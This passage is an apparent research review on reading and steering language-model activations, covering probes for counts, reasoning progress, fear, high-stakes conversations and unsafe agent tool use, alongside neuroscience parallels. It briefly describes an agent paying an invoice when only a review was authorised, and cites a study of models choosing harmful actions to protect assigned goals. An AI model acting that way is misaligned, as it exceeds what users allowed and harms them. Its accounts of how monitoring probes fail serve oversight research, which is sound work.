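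They built documents from 48 short sentences such as "The lamp is bright." The language switched between English and German every three sentences, and the topic switched between house and field every four. They then trained linear probes on the middle layer of ten models to read the number of sentences since each kind of switch (0, 1 or 2). Guessing would be right a third of the time. The probes were right 84 to 96 percent of the time for language but only 40 to 53 percent for topic.

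A probe could get some of these right by detecting that a switch had just happened. The researchers therefore left out the sentences where a switch had occurred and tested whether the probes could distinguish one sentence since the switch from two. The probes were right 89 percent of the time for language and 60 percent for topic, where chance is 50 percent.

The researchers removed each count in turn to test whether the two used separate directions. The average activations for 0, 1 and 2 sentences since a switch are three points, which define a plane. The researchers deleted the part of every activation that lay in that plane, trained a new probe on what remained and tested it on other documents. Retraining matters because the old probe could fail even if the information were still available in other directions.

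| Count | Accuracy before removal | Own plane removed | Other count's plane removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences since language switch | 89.7% | 42.6% | 88.8% |
| Sentences since topic switch | 48.6% | 39.9% | 48.1% |

Removing a count's own plane eliminated most of the accuracy above chance, while removing the other count's plane made little difference. The two planes are not fully separate, since the smallest angle between them averaged 54 degrees, compared with 80 for unrelated planes, and each contains some information about the other count. Removing this shared information barely lowers accuracy because a new probe can find it elsewhere.

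The two counts also combine almost additively. For *a* sentences since a language switch and *b* since a topic switch, the average activation is roughly

$$\mu(a,b) = m + u_a + v_b$$

where *m* is a common average and $u_a$ and $v_b$ are the contributions of the two counts. Departures from this sum made up 10 percent of the variance among the averages, and about 5 percent would be expected from sampling error alone. This is good news for a monitor, because a probe for one count should then work about equally well at every value of the other. The mean and spread of a list of numbers didn't combine so neatly in Llama-3.2-1B.

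Zhang and Marin-Llobet extended the counts to 50 sentences in four models. The probes' rank correlation with the true count fell only from 0.91 to 0.86, but the averages needed about four dimensions instead of two. A single count therefore traces a curve that occupies more dimensions as its range grows. Removing the other count's subspace also did more damage than before, but still far less than removing the count's own subspace.

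When language switches come at regular intervals, the time since the last one determines the time until the next, so a probe could be reading the model's expectation of a switch. This is less likely to be the full explanation because the results were similar when the gaps varied randomly between three and five sentences. A trace of the previous language that fades over a few sentences would also let a probe distinguish one sentence after a switch from two, so the model isn't necessarily counting.

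A live monitor also could not subtract each document's average activation, as the researchers did before fitting the probes, because that average includes sentences that come later.

The two counts were easy to manipulate in the activations, but this had no clear effect on what the models wrote. When an activation was moved from the average for one value of a count to the average for another, the probe read the new value 94 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent for a random shift of the same size. Zhang and Marin-Llobet then changed the number of sentences since the language switch from one to two in the activations, and compared the probabilities of an English and a German continuation. The effect was no larger than that of an equally strong change to the topic count. The difference was positive in five models and averaged −0.005 on a log-odds scale.

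The models keep track of the schedule in some form. Changing it from three sentences to four, with the same time since the last switch, moved the log odds of the continuation by 1.8 to 4.1. The null result applies to one shift, at one token in one layer. The model could still recover the true count from earlier tokens, or the plane could reflect the count without later layers using it.

### Progress through a task

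Reasoning models can write thousands of tokens before they answer, and neither the user nor a monitor knows in advance when they will finish. Raaschou-Jensen, Fierro and Søgaard (2025), in *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models*, define progress after *k* tokens as

$$\text{progress} = \frac{k}{k+r}$$

where *r* is the number of reasoning tokens still to come. They collected solutions to about 25,000 mathematics problems from each of three small models and divided every solution into ten equal parts. A linear probe then had to tell from a single activation which part it came from. They trained the probes only on solutions of up to 16,000 tokens and kept the longer ones for testing. The table gives the results for the middle layer.

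| Model | Accuracy, up to 16,000 tokens | Accuracy, longer | Average error in tenths, up to 16,000 tokens | Average error in tenths, longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 30.7% | 13.1% | 1.57 | 2.95 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 30.1% | 25.2% | 1.43 | 1.60 |
| Qwen3-4B | 35.9% | 21.2% | 1.09 | 2.02 |

Guessing at random would be right 10 percent of the time, and always choosing a middle part would give an average error of 2.5 tenths. All three probes do much better than this on ordinary solutions, but on long ones the probe for DeepScaleR does worse than always choosing a middle part.

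A probe that mainly reads the number of tokens so far would fail in this way. If solutions in the training data typically end after 8,000 tokens, the probe learns to treat token 8,000 as the end, even when a solution runs to 20,000 tokens and is only 40 percent complete. Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues say their probes may partly reflect position and expected length, and they compared the probes with simple length-based rules. One rule divides the current token count by the average length of that model's solutions to the same set of problems.

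On solutions to three other sets of mathematics problems, the best DeepScaleR probe had an average error of 16 percentage points, compared with 19 for this rule. On long solutions, both had an error of 32 points. The Qwen probes did much better than the rule on long solutions. For the 0.6-billion-parameter model, the probe's error was 15 points and the rule's was 22. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the errors were 14 and 37. The Qwen models' activations therefore seem to contain more than a token count. But each comparison used only 30 to 40 long solutions, and these figures are for whichever of six probes did best on the test itself.

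The extra information could still come from the wording. The probes were most certain near the beginning and end of a solution, where a model is likely to restate the problem or announce its answer. Even a probe that read position perfectly would not always measure progress toward a solution, because a model can repeat the same reasoning for 10,000 tokens without getting closer to one.

Some error is unavoidable because the remaining length is not yet fixed. A model that has written 4,000 tokens is 80 percent done if it needs 1,000 more and 50 percent done if it needs another 4,000. When the researchers let each model continue from the same point eight times, the implied progress typically varied by 3 to 7 percentage points around its average. This variation is well below the probes' errors, so more accurate readings should be possible.

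They also trained the models to write progress estimates into their reasoning. The best of these models, a version of Qwen3-4B, had an average estimation error of 16 points on mathematics problems, but its accuracy in solving them fell from 63 to 58 percent. Fine-tuning on the same solutions without progress estimates produced most of the same loss. On logic and spatial puzzles, the length rules often matched or beat the models' estimates.

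The monkeys' timing suggests a stricter test, which is whether a probe trained on short solutions also works on long ones. In the dimensions that stretched, the monkeys' neural activity followed the same path for every wait, but more slowly for longer waits. If a language model's activations did the same, the probe would work on both short and long solutions, but the DeepScaleR probe did not. A researcher could also compare activations at token 4,000 in solutions that end at token 5,000 and at token 16,000. Real progress is 80 percent in the first and 25 percent in the second, but a probe that reads the token count would return the same value for both. Another test would be to add 1,000 tokens of irrelevant text to a solution, which should not change the estimate from a probe that reads completed work.

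## Risk and danger

In everyday speech, risk means the possibility of loss or injury. Economists use the word for the spread of possible outcomes. *Economic risk coding by single neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex* (O’Neill and Schultz, 2015) illustrates the economic meaning with two coin-toss games. One pays 90p for heads and 10p for tails, and the other pays 60p and 40p. Both pay 50p on average, but the standard deviation is 40p in the first game and 10p in the second, so the first is riskier, even though a player can't lose money in either.

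People monitoring a language model usually use "risk" in other senses, such as the severity of the harm that could follow from a situation (liver failure after an overdose, for example) or the chance that the model's own action is unsafe (for example, that it tells the Tylenol user where to buy more tablets). Spread, severity and the chance of an unsafe action can vary separately. A dose that is certain to kill has the greatest severity but no spread, and the chance of an unsafe action is low if the model tells the user to call an ambulance.

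### Neurons that track the spread of rewards

In 2003 Christopher Fiorillo and colleagues recorded dopamine neurons in monkeys that saw cues for different probabilities of reward. A reward of size 1 and probability *p* has an average of *p* and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is highest at *p* = 0.5. Schultz (2010), in *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk*, describes a brief burst after the cue that grew with the probability of reward. In about a third of the neurons, activity also climbed slowly between the cue and the reward, and it climbed most when the probability was 0.5.

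These two responses would make the population's activity trace a curve. If the burst is proportional to the average reward and the slow climb to the standard deviation, then

$$(p-0.5)^2 + p(1-p) = 0.25$$

so activity follows a half circle as the probability rises from 0 to 1. The ends of this arc have the same spread, namely none, and opposite averages. A linear decoder can read the spread from one axis and the probability from the other.

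The slow climb also grew with the standard deviation when the monkeys received one of two equally likely amounts. The probability stayed at 0.5 in these trials, so it can't explain the growth.

O'Neill and Schultz used the same design in the orbitofrontal cortex, in an experiment they first published in 2010. Monkeys saw cues for three gambles with the same average reward but different spreads. The monkeys preferred the riskier gambles, so a neuron that seemed to track risk might only have tracked how much the monkey wanted the option. To check, the researchers added cues for guaranteed rewards of different sizes. Of 126 neurons tested with both kinds of cue, 16 tracked risk, 42 tracked value and 7 tracked both. The risk signal didn't depend on what the cue looked like or which way the monkey had to move its eyes.

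Some of these neurons fired more as risk grew and others fired less. *Differential coding of uncertain reward in rat insular and orbitofrontal cortex* reports that decreases outnumbered increases in the rat's orbitofrontal cortex soon after a cue. Because increases and decreases can cancel out, the population's average firing rate may not show the signal, as with confidence in monkeys.

Neurons can track risk even when no cue signals it. In *Primate prefrontal neurons signal economic risk*, monkeys had to learn from recent experience how variable the rewards were, and 90 of 205 prefrontal neurons tracked the variability of the rewards for a particular eye movement.

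Dopamine neurons may encode more than the spread. Some are optimistic, in the sense that pleasant surprises change their predictions more than disappointments do, and others are pessimistic. Suppose a reward is 1 or 9 drops of water with equal probability, and an optimistic neuron weights pleasant surprises three times as heavily as disappointments. Its prediction *e* stops changing when

$$3(9-e) = e-1, \qquad \text{so} \qquad e = 7$$

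A pessimistic neuron with the opposite weights settles at 3. If the reward is always 5 drops, both neurons settle at 5. The gap between their predictions indicates the spread of rewards, and neurons with many degrees of optimism can indicate the shape of the whole distribution. Neurons also differ in how much they discount delayed rewards, so comparing them indicates when a reward is due.

Sousa, Bujalski and colleagues (2025) tested this in *A multidimensional distributional map of future reward in dopamine neurons*, using mice that smelled odours predicting rewards of different sizes and delays. According to the Champalimaud Foundation's *Many Possible Futures* (2025), the neurons together encoded how large a reward might be and when it might come, and this code predicted how the mice behaved while they waited. When rewards usually came late, the neurons' weighting of delay changed, which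 a decoder would have to allow for, but the optimistic neurons stayed more optimistic than the rest. The study's supplementary table lists 43 identified neurons across 21 sessions in six mice, with at most six neurons in any session. The map therefore describes neurons pooled from many sessions, and reading it from one mouse at one moment would be harder.

### A fear reading that rises with the dose

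The dose-response test from the Tylenol example comes from a study of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, wanted to know whether Anthropic's model represents emotions such as fear, and whether those representations respond to the meaning of a situation. They built a vector for each of 171 emotion words:

1. Claude wrote 1,200 short stories in which a character feels the emotion, 12 on each of 100 topics.
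2. The researchers averaged the activations in each story from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent.
3. They averaged the results over all the stories for that emotion and subtracted the average over all emotions, which removes whatever the stories have in common.
4. They ran the model on emotionally neutral transcripts, found the principal components that held half the variance there, and removed those directions from the vector.

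The last step targets nuisance variation. If $u_1,\dots,u_k$ are the neutral components, the cleaned vector is

$$v_{\text{clean}} = v - \sum_i (v\cdot u_i)\,u_i$$

For example, if *v* is (3, 4) and the only neutral component lies along the first axis, cleaning leaves (0, 4). Cleaning made the readings less noisy from token to token, though the main findings also held with the original vectors. It can't remove a confound that hardly varies in neutral text, such as the vocabulary of frightening stories.

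In the dose-response test, a user wrote that they had just taken a certain amount of Tylenol for back pain, and only the amount changed between prompts. The researchers read the activations at the colon after "Assistant", just before the reply. As the dose rose from safe to dangerous, the reading for "afraid" rose and the reading for "calm" fell.

Sofroniew and colleagues also compared layers, using a message like the Tylenol example with doses of 1,000 and 8,000 milligrams. At the digit that differed, early layers showed no systematic difference in fear. In later layers, the reading for "terrified" was higher for the larger dose, and the difference peaked at the colon. This is consistent with the language model combining the number with the rest of the message instead of responding to the digit alone.

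Scherbakov and colleagues tested whether the size of the number alone could explain the rise in Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. They varied doses of Tylenol, ibuprofen and cough syrup, as well as the number of steps a user had walked. The steps ran from 1,000 to 9,000, the same range as the Tylenol doses in milligrams. In each model, the two vectors they displayed rose with all three medicines but stayed nearly flat for steps.

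However, the researchers chose those vectors after seeing the results. They ranked 1,036 vectors by the average rise across the medicines minus the rise with steps, so the ranking favoured vectors that rose little with steps. They compared the top-ranked vectors with only one random direction per model, although the best of 1,036 random directions would also have shown some rise. It would be more convincing to choose the vectors using Tylenol and ibuprofen, then test them on cough syrup and a new control.

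Even a clean dose response isn't a risk estimate, because nobody assigned a danger level to each dose. The test can show that fear rises with the dose, but not whether the size of each rise matches the increase in danger. Fear also responds to more than danger. The emotion vectors differ mainly in how pleasant and how intense the emotion is, and these two axes correlate at 0.81 and 0.66 with people's ratings of the same emotions. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) found the same pleasantness axis in two open models, with correlations of 0.76 and 0.83. "Afraid" and "calm" differ in both pleasantness and intensity, so any upsetting message might move their readings. A further control could vary a number that makes a message sadder but no more dangerous, such as how many years someone had owned a dog that just died.

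What an emotion reading measures also depends on where it is taken. Across eight test messages, readings at the colon predicted the emotion of the model's reply with a correlation of 0.87, compared with 0.59 for readings at the end of the user's message. A high fear reading at the colon may therefore partly reflect how alarmed the reply will sound. The readings also follow the emotion relevant to the current phrase and don't stay high throughout a conversation, so a drop in fear doesn't show that the danger has passed.

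### Probes for high-stakes conversations

A more direct approach is to train a probe on conversations labelled by how much is at stake. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* did this with Llama-3.3-70B, using activations from layer 31 of 80. GPT-4o wrote the training conversations, scored the stakes of each from 1 to 10, and rated its confidence in each score. The researchers discarded every conversation that scored 4 to 7 or had a confidence below 8, which left a clear gap between high and low stakes. They also removed examples that a classifier could sort too easily by single words such as "minor".

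The researchers compared six ways of combining tokens. An attention probe, a softmax probe and a simple mean worked best, while using only the last token consistently did poorly. The softmax probe averages the scores of all tokens but gives higher scores more weight. The researchers suggest that these three did well because judging the stakes often requires the whole conversation.

The probes had a mean AUROC above 0.91 on six datasets unlike the training data, including medical notes and attempts to provoke harmful replies. They performed about as well as separate monitoring models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, but needed only about a millionth of the computation because they reuse activations that the main model computes anyway. The test data excluded ambiguous cases, so the AUROC doesn't show how the probes handle borderline conversations.

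AUROC also doesn't show how hard it would be to use the probe alone. At a threshold that wrongly flags 1 percent of low-stakes conversations, the best probe caught 43 percent of high-stakes ones, and the best monitoring model caught 55 percent. If 100 of every 100,000 conversations are high-stakes, the probe would raise 43 correct alarms and 999 false ones. The researchers therefore recommend using the probe as a filter. In one combination, an 8-billion-parameter monitor checked only the 40 percent of conversations where the probe was least certain, and the pair did as well as the monitor did alone when it checked every conversation.

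The probe's mistakes show that it still depends on wording. It flagged a question about leaving through emergency exit doors to collect a food delivery, but not after the researchers removed the word "emergency". Jokes lowered the scores of some serious messages, as did placing a harmful request after a harmless one about a trip to Barcelona. Tsatsos found a similar weakness in probes for harmful requests. The probes flagged 29 to 42 percent of the benign prompts that sounded harmful in a set unrelated to the training data.

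### When the agent's action is unsafe

A model that works as an agent can do harm without anyone writing a harmful message. In an example from *Agent Safety from Within* (Jiao and Anderson, 2026), a user asks an agent to check an invoice, and the agent pays it. The vendor and the amount are correct, but the user authorised only a review. Most guard models (separate models that label text as safe or unsafe) learned to detect harmful content and tend to miss this kind of unsafe tool use.

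Jiao and Anderson compared pairs of recorded agent sessions with identical messages and final actions. The only difference was that in one session, the description of the tool the agent called lacked some information, which made the call unsafe. The outputs of three guard models ranked the unsafe session higher no more often than chance. But a difference-of-means direction in the same models' activations ranked up to 94 percent of pairs correctly, and up to 98 percent in ordinary language models. When the researchers made the same change to a tool the agent never called, accuracy fell to near chance, so the direction doesn't just detect missing text.

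The direction for harmful content is nearly perpendicular to the one for unsafe tool use. Two noisy estimates could look perpendicular by chance, so Jiao and Anderson split the pairs for each type of harm in half and compared the directions from the two halves. Their cosine similarity reached 0.81 in one model and 0.87 in another, so the estimates were stable. These models therefore don't represent danger along a single direction, and a probe trained on only one type of harm may miss the other.

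They then trained a linear probe on sessions from six benchmarks at once. The table gives the macro-F1 score, which averages performance on safe and unsafe sessions and is 100 for a perfect detector. The refined version combines several layers of Qwen3-4B.

| Detector | Trained on all six benchmarks | Tested benchmark left out of training |
|---|---|---|
| Best guard model | 62.3 | 61.1 |
| Linear probe | 80.7 | 62.6 |
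| Refined probe | 86.2 | 65.7 |

The guard model was not trained on these benchmarks from Jiao and Anderson, so its score differs between the columns only because the test sessions differ. The probe's large advantage in the first column comes mostly from training on similar sessions. On unfamiliar benchmarks, the linear probe scores only slightly higher than the guard model on average and beats it on only two of the six.

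The probe also reads the activations of a model that processes a finished recording, which is labelled unsafe if any step was unsafe. It therefore detects unsafe actions that have already happened. Estimating the chance that an agent's next action will be unsafe would require activations from that agent before it acts, labelled with what it did next.

### Certainty of danger and severity of harm

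*Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) trains a small network on Llama-3.1-8B's activations to separate harmful prompts from benign ones, and calls the output a risk score. Because the training labels are yes-or-no, the score measures how certain the network is that a prompt is harmful, not how severe the harm would be. Suppose a perfectly calibrated probe gives 0.99 to a clear description of a minor overdose and 0.60 to a vague message that may describe a fatal one. If the severities are 2 and 10 on a ten-point scale, the expected harms are about 2 and 6, so the probe ranks the messages in the wrong order.

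Methods that don't train a probe can have the same limitation. *Silent Alarm* (Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues, 2026) used the J-lens to count words about danger, illegality and refusal in the activations just before a reply, then used AUROC to measure how well these counts separate dangerous prompts from harmless ones that sound alarming. Such controls test whether the model has understood the request, but the comparison doesn't show whether a worse danger produces a higher count.

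A high correlation with severity doesn't show that a probe distinguishes degrees of danger. If severity has ten equally common levels, a probe that outputs 0 for the lower five and 1 for the upper five has a Spearman correlation of 0.87 with severity, even though it can't distinguish levels within either half. A test of graded severity therefore has to measure the correlation separately among dangerous cases and among safe ones. It also has to vary severity and the clarity of the evidence one at a time, keeping the other constant. Since different types of harm can have different directions, the test should exclude whole types of harm from training, as well as individual messages.

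Researchers could start with the high-stakes dataset, which would take little extra work. They could apply the probe trained on scores of 1 to 3 and 8 to 10 to the discarded conversations that scored 4 to 7. If the probe tracks severity, its readings for these conversations should fall between its readings for the two training groups and rise from 4 to 7.

For finer labels, one candidate is a severity scale built from a model's own choices. Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, asked Qwen2.5-32B which of two harmful actions was more severe, for many pairs of actions. They then gave each harm a position *v* so that

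$$P(j \text{ is more severe than } k) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(v_j-v_k)}}$$

The scores follow the Bradley–Terry model, which is also used to rate chess players. A gap of 1 between two scores means the language model picks the worse harm 73 percent of the time, and a gap of 2 means 88 percent. The resulting order agreed with the language model's preferred answer for 98 percent of pairs, and it ran roughly from minor disruption to the deaths of 100 people.

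The scale also helps predict other choices. When the model had to choose between causing a harm and giving up an assigned goal, the harm's severity and the goal's importance, measured in the same way, together explained over half the variation in its preferences on conflicts not used in the fit. Severity is therefore a plausible quantity to look for in the activations, but Jaipersaud and Creager worked only from the model's outputs. A researcher could look for it by recording the activations for several descriptions of each harm, training a probe on them to predict *v*, and testing the probe on new harms.

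The labels would have two weaknesses. The gap between two harms measures how consistently the model judges one to be worse, not how much worse it is. If the model always judges 100 deaths to be worse than ten and ten to be worse than a broken leg, both gaps are very large and we learn little from their exact sizes. The scale also reflects the model's opinion, so a model that underestimates the danger of paracetamol would supply misleading labels for a danger probe. Ratings by doctors would provide a check on the labels.

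Some existing scales mix severity with likelihood. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes OpenAI's four levels for grading replies, from negligible to high. A reply can be negligible because the worst outcome is mild or because harm is extremely unlikely. Combining severity and likelihood is reasonable for comparing models, but in monitoring, the output of a probe trained on these levels wouldn't show which one had changed.

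### Steering a model's attitude to risk

A model can estimate the possible outcomes correctly and still be cautious or reckless about them. In *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) studied Gemma-2-9B's attitude to risk. They offered the model pairs of gambles with prizes of $0, $50 and $100. After each choice, they kept the chosen gamble and replaced the other with a new random one. Over 3,000 choices, the model picked the gambles it preferred more often, which gave a preference score for every mixture of prizes. They then fitted a regression that predicted this score from the activations, and used its weights as a steering vector.

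Adding the vector made the model more willing to gamble, for example by choosing an 80 percent chance of $4,000 over a certain $3,000, and subtracting it made the model more cautious. The vector also changed the model's ratings of how risky 150 everyday events were, on a scale from 1 to 7. A vector built by contrasting words about risk with words about safety had little effect on the choices, so a direction that distinguishes these words doesn't necessarily influence decisions about risk.

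What the successful vector represents is less clear. The gambles differed in average payout as well as spread, so the preference score also measures how valuable a gamble is. O'Neill and Schultz avoided this problem by keeping the average payout fixed. That could work here too, for instance by comparing a certain $50 with an even chance of $0 or $100. The best layer for changing choices was 39 of 42, while the best for changing risk ratings was 8, so the two effects may not come from the same quantity.

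### Criterion and sensitivity

A change in risk ratings or warnings can also mean either of two things. The model may have become better at telling dangerous cases from safe ones, or it may have become readier to call anything dangerous. Signal detection theory separates these. Suppose that dangerous and safe cases produce two overlapping bell curves of internal evidence, and the model gives a warning whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold. Sensitivity, written *d′*, is the distance between the centres of the curves in standard deviations. The criterion, *c*, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. Both follow from the hit rate *H*, which is the share of dangerous cases that get a warning, and the false-alarm rate *F*:

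$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac12\,[\,z(H)+z(F)\,]$$

where *z* converts a proportion to the matching position on a standard bell curve. A high criterion means that the model needs strong evidence before it warns. When an operator lowers a probe's alarm threshold, only the criterion changes.

In *FearCaut-Qwen*, Zhou (2026) used these measures to test how a fear vector affects judgements of earthquake damage. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that processes images as well as text, classified photographs of buildings and was very reluctant to call any unsafe. Zhou derived a fear direction from emotional scenes that contained no damaged buildings and added it to the model's activations. The number of false alarms after steering in the table was calculated from the published values of *d′* and *c*.

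| | Unsafe buildings flagged | Other buildings flagged | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without steering | 10 of 37 | 0 of 28 | 1.52 | 1.35 |
| With fear added | 28 of 37 | 10 of 28 | 1.03 | −0.16 |

The model caught nearly three times as many unsafe buildings, but mainly because it flagged buildings on much weaker evidence. Subtracting the fear direction eliminated the warnings, while a random direction and a happiness direction had no significant effect.

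The apparent loss of sensitivity is less certain than the change in criterion. A false-alarm rate of zero would make *d′* infinite, so Zhou used a standard correction that treats zero false alarms as half of one. If the unsteered model had flagged one safe building, its *d′* would have been 1.03, the same as with fear added. Adding fear would still have lowered the criterion by about 1.3.

Average ratings can't show whether a model has become better at recognising danger or just readier to report it. If Zhu and colleagues' vector raised every rating by one point, the model would describe the world as more dangerous but would be no better at recognising danger. Similarly, a higher fear reading in one conversation than in another may reflect stronger evidence of harm or a greater readiness to report danger. Testing the reading on matched safe and dangerous messages within each conversation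 would separate the two. Greater readiness would raise the readings for both kinds of message, while better recognition would widen the gap between them.

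## Does the model act on the quantity that is read?

A probe can be accurate even if nothing later in the model depends on what it reads. Neuroscientists face the same problem. Zylberberg and Shadlen could use activity in a monkey's lateral intraparietal area to predict whether its judgement of moving dots was right. But *Lateral intraparietal area (LIP) is largely effector-specific in free-choice decisions* cites an experiment in which silencing this area had no effect on such judgements. When monkeys chose freely between targets, though, silencing it made them less likely to choose targets on the side represented by the silenced neurons.

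A null result can mislead too. *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation* describes four monkeys that judged either the motion of dots or the order of two flashes. Silencing parietal cortex impaired their decisions, but the monkeys compensated at two time scales. An animal may therefore have been using an area even if it behaves normally after the area is silenced.

A brain signal that predicts a choice may contribute to the choice, or it may be a consequence of the choice that other brain areas send back. *Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex* separates the two by recording electrical activity in two visual areas before and after silencing the neurons there. Any choice signal that remains after the silencing must come from other areas.

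Stimulation tests a code more directly. In *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state*, researchers decoded a graded state related to aggression from the hypothalamus of mice. When they activated five of the neurons that contributed most to it in repeated two-second pulses, the network accumulated the pulses. *Encoding of female mating dynamics by a hypothalamic line attractor* reports that activity pushed off a similar line attractor returned to the nearest point on it. These experiments show that the network maintains a graded state, but researchers also have to measure behaviour to find out whether the animal acts on it.

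### Four tests of use

The corresponding tests for language models are easier to run because a researcher can change any number in an activation and rerun the same prompt. They are listed here from weakest to strongest.

| Test | Example with the Tylenol message | What a positive result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | Delete the danger subspace | The reply depends on something in that subspace |
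| Patching | Copy the subspace's content from an 8,000-milligram message into a 1,000-milligram one | That content can make the reply more urgent |
| Graded steering | Raise the danger reading in equal steps | The reply becomes more urgent step by step |
| Prediction with controls | State in advance how urgent the reply should become, and check unrelated answers too | The model uses the quantity on this scale, and the change disturbs little else |

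If erasing a quantity from a model's activations causes specific damage, that is convincing evidence that the model uses the quantity. For example, erasing the character count from Claude 3.5 Haiku mainly hurt its predictions of line breaks. Finding no damage is weaker evidence that the quantity is unused, because the model may hold a copy elsewhere, as may be the case with the count of sentences since a language switch.

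Patching can show that a model ignores a shape that probes find easily. Llama-3.1-8B represents the months in a circle, so it might work out the month six months after August by moving halfway round. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, tested this by searching for small subspaces that carry each part of the question. To patch a subspace, they computed

$$h = h_o + R\,(R^\top h_c - R^\top h_o)$$

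where $h_o$ is the original activation, $h_c$ comes from another question and the columns of $R$ span the subspace. Suppose the original question asks for two months after April and the other one for six months after October. If the subspace carries the starting month, the patched model should answer "December", two months after October.

Such patches worked more than 95 percent of the time just before the feed-forward part of layer 18. Just after that part, the success rate for the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, which suggests the model had by then combined the two inputs. The same happened with ordinary sums. But probes could not reliably find the circle for the answer at that position until layers 22 to 25.

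Feucht and colleagues then patched between sums and months. Content from "6+8=" made the model answer a month question with "February", the second month, about as often as it normally answers such questions correctly. In the other direction, content from "six months after August" made the model complete a sum with 14, or sometimes 114. Such patches produced the predicted number in over 60 percent of cases and never produced a month. To find the month six months after August, the model therefore adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and only later converts the result to February. It doesn't rotate the circle to find the answer, even though a probe could read "August" from it.

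### Why a good probe can be a poor control

Graded steering needs a direction to add to the activation, and adding the probe's weights can change quantities other than the one the probe reads. In the earlier example, the activation's first number is danger plus message length and its second is length alone. The best probe for danger has weights of 1 and −1. Adding those weights to the activation raises danger by 2 but also lowers length by 1. Adding the difference of means, (1, 0), raises danger by 1 and leaves length unchanged.

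*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* compared a range of directions between these two types in three models. It measured each direction's steering effect at the same level of side effect, defined as the average change in next-word predictions on unrelated sentences. The best probes had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of means. But for truthfulness, the best probe's direction had only 21 to 64 percent of the steering effect of the difference of means. For sentiment, the two steered about equally well.

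In the study, steering the models toward "unknown" made them decline to answer 18 to 44 percentage points more often on questions where their wrong answers were unstable, compared with 1 to 9 points for steering in a random direction. On questions where they confidently repeated the same wrong answer, the increase was only 2 to 5 points. Steering that works on unstable errors may therefore do little about confident ones.

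Curvature makes the mismatch worse. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), on models that control robots, gives the example of a helix:

$$\varphi(t) = (t,\ \cos t,\ \sin t)$$

A linear probe reads *t* exactly from the first coordinate, but increasing *t* by half a turn also requires changing the sign of the other two. Adding π to the first coordinate alone makes the probe read the new value exactly but leaves the activation a distance of 2 from the correct point.

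### Steering along a curve

In May 2026, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, tested whether following the curve solves this problem. They asked Llama-3.1-8B questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages, such as which day comes four days after Monday. They then fitted two curves for each task:

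1. For the activation curve, they took activations from layer 28 of 32 and reduced them to 64 principal components. They averaged the activations for all questions with the same answer and drew a smooth curve, a cubic spline, through the averages in order. For weekdays and months, the curve closes into a loop.
2. For the behaviour curve, they took the probabilities the model gave to each possible answer, plus one category for everything else. They averaged these in the same way, took square roots and fitted another spline. Taking square roots makes the ordinary distance between two points a standard measure of how much the distributions differ, the Hellinger distance.

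Distances along the two curves matched closely. The researchers then replaced the model's activation with 50 successive points between two answers, either along the activation curve or along a straight line. They repeated this for every pair of answers, using 16 prompts. To score a path, they measured how far each output distribution *p* was from the nearest distribution *q* on the behaviour curve, and accumulated the distances:

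$$d(p,q) = -\log\sum_i \sqrt{p_i q_i}$$

Identical distributions have a distance of 0. If the model puts all its probability on Friday but the nearest natural distribution is split evenly between Friday and Saturday, the distance is 0.35.

| Task | Match with behaviour distances: curve | Match: straight line | Departure from natural outputs: curve | Departure: straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
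| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

The match is a correlation. On average, steering along the curve made outputs depart 2.8 times less from natural ones than steering along a straight line. Moving from Monday to Thursday along the curve made Tuesday and then Wednesday the most likely answer on the way, while the straight line made the probability jump between non-adjacent days. Sarfati and colleagues had found a related problem with lists of numbers, where straight-line steering widened the predicted spread.

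Wurgaft and colleagues also worked backwards, choosing a path along the behaviour curve and searching for activations that would produce it. The resulting paths followed the activation curve with an R squared of 0.47 to 0.78, compared with 0.23 to 0.42 for straight lines. This is stronger evidence than the forward test alone, because they searched for activations that gave the right outputs, not for ones that followed a curve. Steering along surfaces also worked when the model had learned a grid of arbitrary words from its prompt, and it could change the grid's two coordinates separately.

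In all these tasks, the model is asked for the quantity itself, so its output shows directly whether steering worked. Wurgaft and colleagues note that they changed outputs directly, not quantities the model still had to use in further reasoning. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, the model combined its inputs at layer 18, so steering at layer 28 probably edited an answer the model had already computed.

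### When a straight line does as well

*Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (Oozeer, Raval and colleagues, 2026) compared the same two kinds of path on the same four tasks in the chat version of the model and found almost no difference. It also tested a path based on a small network that had learned how far apart the model's output distributions are. In the table, lower scores mean more natural outputs. The last two columns give the share of paths that ended with the target as the model's top answer.

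| Task | Straight line | Fitted curve | Learned path | Target reached: line and curve | Target reached: learned path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.1014 | 0.1011 | 0.0085 | 29% | 76% |
| Months | 0.1116 | 0.1152 | 0.0456 | 100% | 100% |
| Letters | 0.0261 | 0.0232 | 0.0352 | 42% | 48% |
| Ages | 0.1882 | 0.2076 | 0.5308 | 100% | 100% |

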